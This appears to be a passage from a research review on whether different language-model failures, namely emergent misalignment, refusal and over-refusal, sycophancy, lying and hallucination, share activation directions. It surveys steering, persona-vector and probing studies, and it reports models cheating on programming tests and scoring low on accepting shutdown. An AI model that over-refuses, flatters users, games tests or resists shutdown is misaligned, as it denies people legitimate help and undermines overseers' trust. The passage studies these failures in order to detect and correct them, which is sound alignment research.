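
One experiment could decide between these possibilities. Using a single model, researchers would extract the subspace from the three advice domains only and fix it before any training. They would then train copies of the model on medical advice, insecure code, medical advice written as code, and insecure code explained as advice, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They would compute each copy's misaligned direction from prose answers to the same questions, so that the presence of code could not affect it, and measure how much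 of that direction lies in the subspace.

They would also repeat the training with the subspace removed, and again with a random subspace of equal activation variance removed instead. If training on insecure code without the shared subspace caused no broad misalignment, but the model still learned to write insecure code, the subspace would be a shared cause, even if the cosines between the trained models were low. If the misalignment remained, insecure code would need its own correction.

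The test needs a model that gives enough misaligned answers to average. Fine-tuning on insecure code had too little effect on Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model. Rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which reached 10.4% misalignment, would be a better starting point, but the comparison with full fine-tuning would need another model.

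## Refusal, character traits and sharing between kinds of failure

Researchers induce emergent misalignment through fine-tuning, but chat models also fail without any harmful fine-tuning. For example, they can accept harmful requests or refuse harmless ones (over-refusal). Refusal is a useful test case because it seems to involve many directions, yet steering along almost any of them has a similar effect. The evidence is more mixed on whether different kinds of failure, such as flattery and lying, share directions.

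### Eleven kinds of refusal

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal. They found it by taking the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, and adding it made models refuse even harmless requests. But models also decline for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a request is incomplete or needs an ability they lack.

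*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven categories of request that a model might decline, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each category, it calculated a mean-difference direction from 32 requests of that kind and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety-related categories were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

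Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has many distinct directions, but cosines of this size are hard to interpret. If every pair had a cosine of 0.5, the best single direction would account for 55% of the total squared length of all eleven, a large shared part. However, ten of the eleven directions also share a subtracted baseline, harmless requests drawn from the same pool, which can by itself produce cosines of about 0.5. The geometry alone therefore does not show whether these refusals have anything in common.

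The researchers assembled 100 requests that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each set. They then steered the model by adding each direction in turn. The table gives the percentage of each set that the model refused, starting with the requests it should refuse.

| Source of the direction | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
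| No steering | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| General unsafe requests | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 |
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Professional advice | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Treating the model as a person | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Requests beyond its abilities | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

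Refusal and over-refusal rose together along almost every direction. None of the directions made the models better at telling requests they should refuse from requests they should answer, and overall accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control over how often the model refuses, whichever direction one uses.

The directions may differ more than they appear to in the table, because differences between them can't show up when a model refuses nearly everything. At lower strengths, the directions for non-safety categories took effect somewhat more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect in Qwen, so not every refusal direction works in every model.

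### A shared core with specific features

The directions did change how the models refused. Steering along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced answers stressing that it is not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and those for unsafe requests produced warnings about harm or illegality.

A simple model shows how the rate of refusal could stay the same while the wording changes. Suppose the direction for category i is

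dᵢ = (c + sᵢ) / √2,

where c is a unit vector common to all the categories, sᵢ is a unit vector specific to one of them, and all these vectors are at right angles. Any two of the directions then have a cosine of 0.5. Adding 10 units of any dᵢ moves the activation 7.1 units along c and 7.1 units along sᵢ. If c determines whether the model refuses and sᵢ determines what it says, every direction will give the same refusal rate in different words.

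Joad and colleagues found something similar when they broke activations into sparse features. At a token just before the model's response, they looked for features that were active more often for refused requests than for answered ones. A small core of features ranked highly across the categories, but many others, such as those linked to legal disclaimers, appeared in only one or a few. Steering along the average of a category's ten top-ranked features again raised both refusal and over-refusal, while random features had much weaker effects.

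It is less clear what the core represents. Another language model labelled the features, and it described some of the shared ones as being about harm when they came from one dataset and about missing abilities when they came from another. The core also does not fully explain refusal, since refusals of incomplete or impossible requests partly depend on components outside the safety direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested had regions of up to five dimensions in which all directions affect refusal.

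### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They had a model answer the same questions with instructions to show a trait and with instructions to avoid it, then took the difference between the average activations as the trait's vector. They also found that fine-tuning a model towards one trait could strengthen others. Africa and Irving of Resolution cite these vectors in support of their thousand-dimension proposal.

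The names of the traits can make them seem closer to ordinary failures than they are. For its persona vector, *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines hallucination as making up details to appear more knowledgeable when uncertain. This is bluffing, which is different from repeating a popular misconception. Any overlap between the vectors for evil and hallucination would therefore be weak evidence that malice shares a direction with common factual errors.

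Persona vectors may also overlap because the personas share a writing style. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination with a large set of sparse features. No feature had a cosine above 0.38 with any of the vectors, so no single feature accounts for more than about 14% of a vector's squared length. The evil vector combined features for violence, manipulation and hostile prompts. A feature for elaborate philosophical or dramatic prose was among the ten closest to both the evil vector and the hallucination vector, possibly because models write theatrically both when they play a villain and when they play a bluffer.

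Even a single trait can have several parts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted evil answers by motive, using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's categories of harm as a means to an end, from wounded pride, for an ideal, and for pleasure (sadism). Wounded pride and idealism were rare. As sadism grew early in the persona's development, the direction of the evil vector changed with it. A correction built from such a vector might therefore work better against some kinds of malice than others.

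### Maps of many traits

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) extracted directions for 385 pairs of opposing personality traits from a model with 3,584 numbers per activation. The first principal component of these directions accounted for 37% of the variance, the second for 22%, and the third for less than 10%. These figures imply a participation ratio of roughly 4.4 to 5.4, which is very low for 385 directions.

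The first component mostly tracked intellect and competence, and the second tracked warmth. Psychologists found the same two axes in 1968 when they asked people which traits go together, which suggests that the model learned the structure from human writing. Incompetence and ill will lie mainly on different axes, which counts against a single axis for all failures. If failures were arranged like traits, wrong answers would be far from malicious advice. Failures may be arranged differently, though, because the components describe how a model represents words for character, and a model can represent incompetence accurately without using that representation when it makes a mistake.

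A different choice of characters gives a different main axis. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) collected directions for many roles a model can play. The first component ran from roles close to a chatbot's usual character, such as reviewer and consultant, to fantastical ones, such as ghost and leviathan. The roles' positions along this component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of the three models tested. For personality traits, the first component ran from conscientious and calm to flippant and bitter. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, suggest that a model uses such directions to select the character that best fits the context.

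The assistant axis seems to have little direct overlap with refusal. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.118 between this axis and the refusal direction in Llama, and −0.060 in Qwen. But it also argues that a model's character influences whether it refuses. The two findings are compatible, because later layers can turn a change along one direction into a change along another. Two failures could therefore share a cause early in the network even if their directions are at right angles at the layer where a researcher compares them.

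Studies of smaller sets of traits find that their directions partly overlap. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared directions for seven traits. Those for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) tended to have positive cosines with each other and negative cosines with those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The pattern was clearest in Gemma and weakest in Qwen. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), forcing all the trait directions to be orthogonal made steering much less effective, so the shared part seems to influence behaviour.

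This shared structure may help with monitoring, at least for failures that resemble a recognisable character. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that the first principal component of a set of persona vectors separated harmful from harmless characters and worked as a detector on several new datasets without any labelled examples. Probes for deception and sycophancy also transferred better between datasets when they used only the leading persona components instead of the full activations.

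### The varieties of sycophancy

Like refusal, sycophancy has different forms that share some directions but not others. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compared agreement with users who are right and agreement with users who are wrong. The leading directions for the two had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, but the cosine had dropped to about 0.07 by layer 25, before partly recovering from layer 30 onwards. The direction for flattering praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout. Whether the model appears to distinguish honest agreement from sycophancy therefore depends on the layer.

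*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared three forms of sycophancy, using a 50-dimensional subspace for each. At layer 18, two of the forms shared 17 nearly parallel directions (cosines above 0.9), and another pair shared 13. By layer 34, the first pair shared 37. One shared shift away from ordinary behaviour accounted for about 40% of the variance in these changes. As with refusal, measuring every form against the same baseline may have contributed to this shared shift.

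*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) applied one method to both refusal and sycophancy. Sycophancy about mathematics, science and history occupied overlapping subspaces, even without the part most closely tied to the decision to agree. For both behaviours, interventions on subspaces closer to the decision to agree or refuse had larger and less selective effects. The two behaviours are therefore organised similarly, but this does not mean that they use the same directions.

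### Sycophancy, lying and hallucination

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tested more directly whether two failures use the same parts of a network. In one set of prompts, a user gave a right or wrong answer to a trivia question. In the other, the model saw true and false statements about different facts. Pandey measured how much each attention head's output changed between the true and false versions, then listed the most affected heads for each set.

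If a model has N heads and each list contains √N of them, two random lists will share about one head. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two lists of 15 shared 13. Across twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. The shared heads also wrote in related directions, with cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 between the two tasks. In Gemma, probes transferred between the tasks with an AUROC of 0.83.

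The same heads can write in different directions for different behaviours. Many of the heads involved in factual errors were also involved when the model agreed or disagreed with opinions that have no correct answer, but there they wrote in a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual errors. The overlap in heads was also smaller when Pandey told the models to lie. In Gemma-2-2B, the lists for sycophancy and instructed lying had 6 of 15 heads in common. That is 5.5 times the number expected by chance, but unrelated tasks such as judging sentiment also gave overlaps of four to seven times chance.

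Both of the main comparisons set false content against true content, so the shared heads may detect errors in what the model reads rather than cause it to fail. Silencing them in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but hardly changed accuracy at judging statements, which went from 69% to 70%. This supports the error-detection reading, as the heads seem to help the model resist a mistaken user.

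Pandey's results therefore suggest a shared warning signal that is present in a sycophantic model but does not stop it from agreeing. A monitor could use this signal to flag cases where a model agrees with something it represents as false, but it would miss false claims that the model does not represent as false. The signal can also remain when the behaviour improves. Meta's later training made Llama 3.3 70B about ten times less sycophantic than Llama 3.1 70B, but the shared heads remained.

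Sycophancy and hallucination seem more separate. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) compared corrections for the two in Gemma-3-12B and the medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B. It compared their attention heads, directions and subspaces, and tested whether each correction disturbed the other behaviour. By the paper's combined measure, the two corrections used separate mechanisms. This fits Pandey's findings if a sycophantic model usually detects the user's error, while a hallucinating model often has no correct answer to override.

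### Harmful advice, profanity and broken instructions

Informal experiments have also produced conflicting results. One, posted online in October 2025, compared six fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, one had learned to use profanity in otherwise helpful answers, and one had learned openly malicious behaviour. The experimenter extracted a steering vector from each.

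The two medical vectors, which came from different research groups, had a cosine similarity of 0.85. The profanity and malicious vectors formed a separate cluster, which shared only 5.6% of its variance with the medical cluster. The financial and sports vectors formed a third. By contrast, medical, financial and sports advice all gave similar directions in the Qwen models at the centre of the dispute over convergence.

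The vectors transferred unequally between research groups. Vectors from the group that trained the profanity and malicious models were 57% to 64% effective in another group's advice models, but vectors transferred the other way were only 12% to 15% effective. A vector can evidently affect a model's behaviour even when it is nearly at right angles to that model's own vector. This comparison can't separate the effect of the type of misalignment from differences between the groups, because one group trained the profanity and malicious models and another trained most of the advice models. Having each group train all the types would separate them.

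A smaller experiment, posted on a forum, found the opposite for broken instructions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct held 14 long conversations in which it had to avoid contractions such as "don't", and 12 in which a user tried to get it to break safety rules. Activations from the two kinds of violation had a similarity of 0.86. This is weak evidence for a shared failure direction, because all 12 safety conversations ended in a violation, which left no successful ones for comparison. The similarity may come from something else the conversations had in common, such as their length.

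### Behaviours that rise and fall together

Other evidence comes from behaviour alone. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of shutdown. Another model scored the answers. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the rest, and the first principal component of the scores explained 60.2% of the variance, compared with 7.8% for the second. Self-preservation was the only exception, with a weight of −0.113 on the first component.

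Part of this common factor is general ability. Among the 19 models with a published capability score, the factor's correlation with that score was 0.72, so ability could account for about half of the factor's variation. Petrova and Burden also note that developers may apply similar training to many behaviours at once.

A similar analysis by OpenAI found a weaker pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests of alignment. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, and the first component explained 28.2% of the variance. With shuffled scores, it explained 15.3% to 20.8%, so the tests share some structure, but not much. The difference from Petrova and Burden's 60.2% may be because all 13 models came from one developer. The tests also had many different formats and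 graders, whereas Petrova and Burden used a single judge, whose biases could affect every score.

These 37 could rise and fall together even if each had its own direction, as could the eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues scored. If careful developers corrected all 37 and careless ones corrected none, one component would explain all the variance. Conversely, two failures might depend on the same direction but have almost uncorrelated scores, if the models differ mainly in their knowledge and knowledge affects only one of the failures.

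### Training on beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues changed one model's training and measured what else changed. They wrote conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, in subjects from medicine to law. One model's reinforcement learning used 5% these conversations and 95% ordinary tasks. A comparison model with the same starting point and amount of computation trained only on ordinary tasks.

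The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on three. When the special conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible programming tasks, for example, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations gave no significant improvement on any of ten tests, so the gains depended on the reward and not just the subject matter.

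Differences between developers can't explain these gains, so the gains are stronger evidence of a link between behaviours than correlations across models are. But they could occur without a shared direction. Training on health conversations can reward honesty, caution and openness to correction all at once. If each had its own direction, training could strengthen all three, and each could then help with programming or law. Behaviour would transfer between subjects even if different kinds of failure had nothing in common. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured only behaviour. One could test for a shared direction by rewarding honesty alone, checking whether caution also improved, and comparing the changes in activations.

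A general change in how the model responds could also improve many scores. For example, a model that refuses more often will look better on many tests, though refusing is sometimes the right answer. On the alignment tests, the trained model refused 23.9% of the time and the comparison model 13.2%. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

To check whether refusal explained the improvement, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only the cases where neither model refused. Scores still improved on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 tests measured traits that the model had trained on, and the average gain on the other 13 was 0.061. On tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning, the differences were only 0.002 and −0.003. Refusal therefore explains only part of the broad improvement.

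How closely failures are linked can also depend on a model's earlier training. The researchers fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one that had trained on the beneficial traits and one that had received no reinforcement learning. Their scores on a health test fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35, but on a general test of misalignment the first model's score fell by 0.08 and the second's by 0.36. The comparison didn't include a model with ordinary reinforcement learning, which might have given the same protection as training on the traits.
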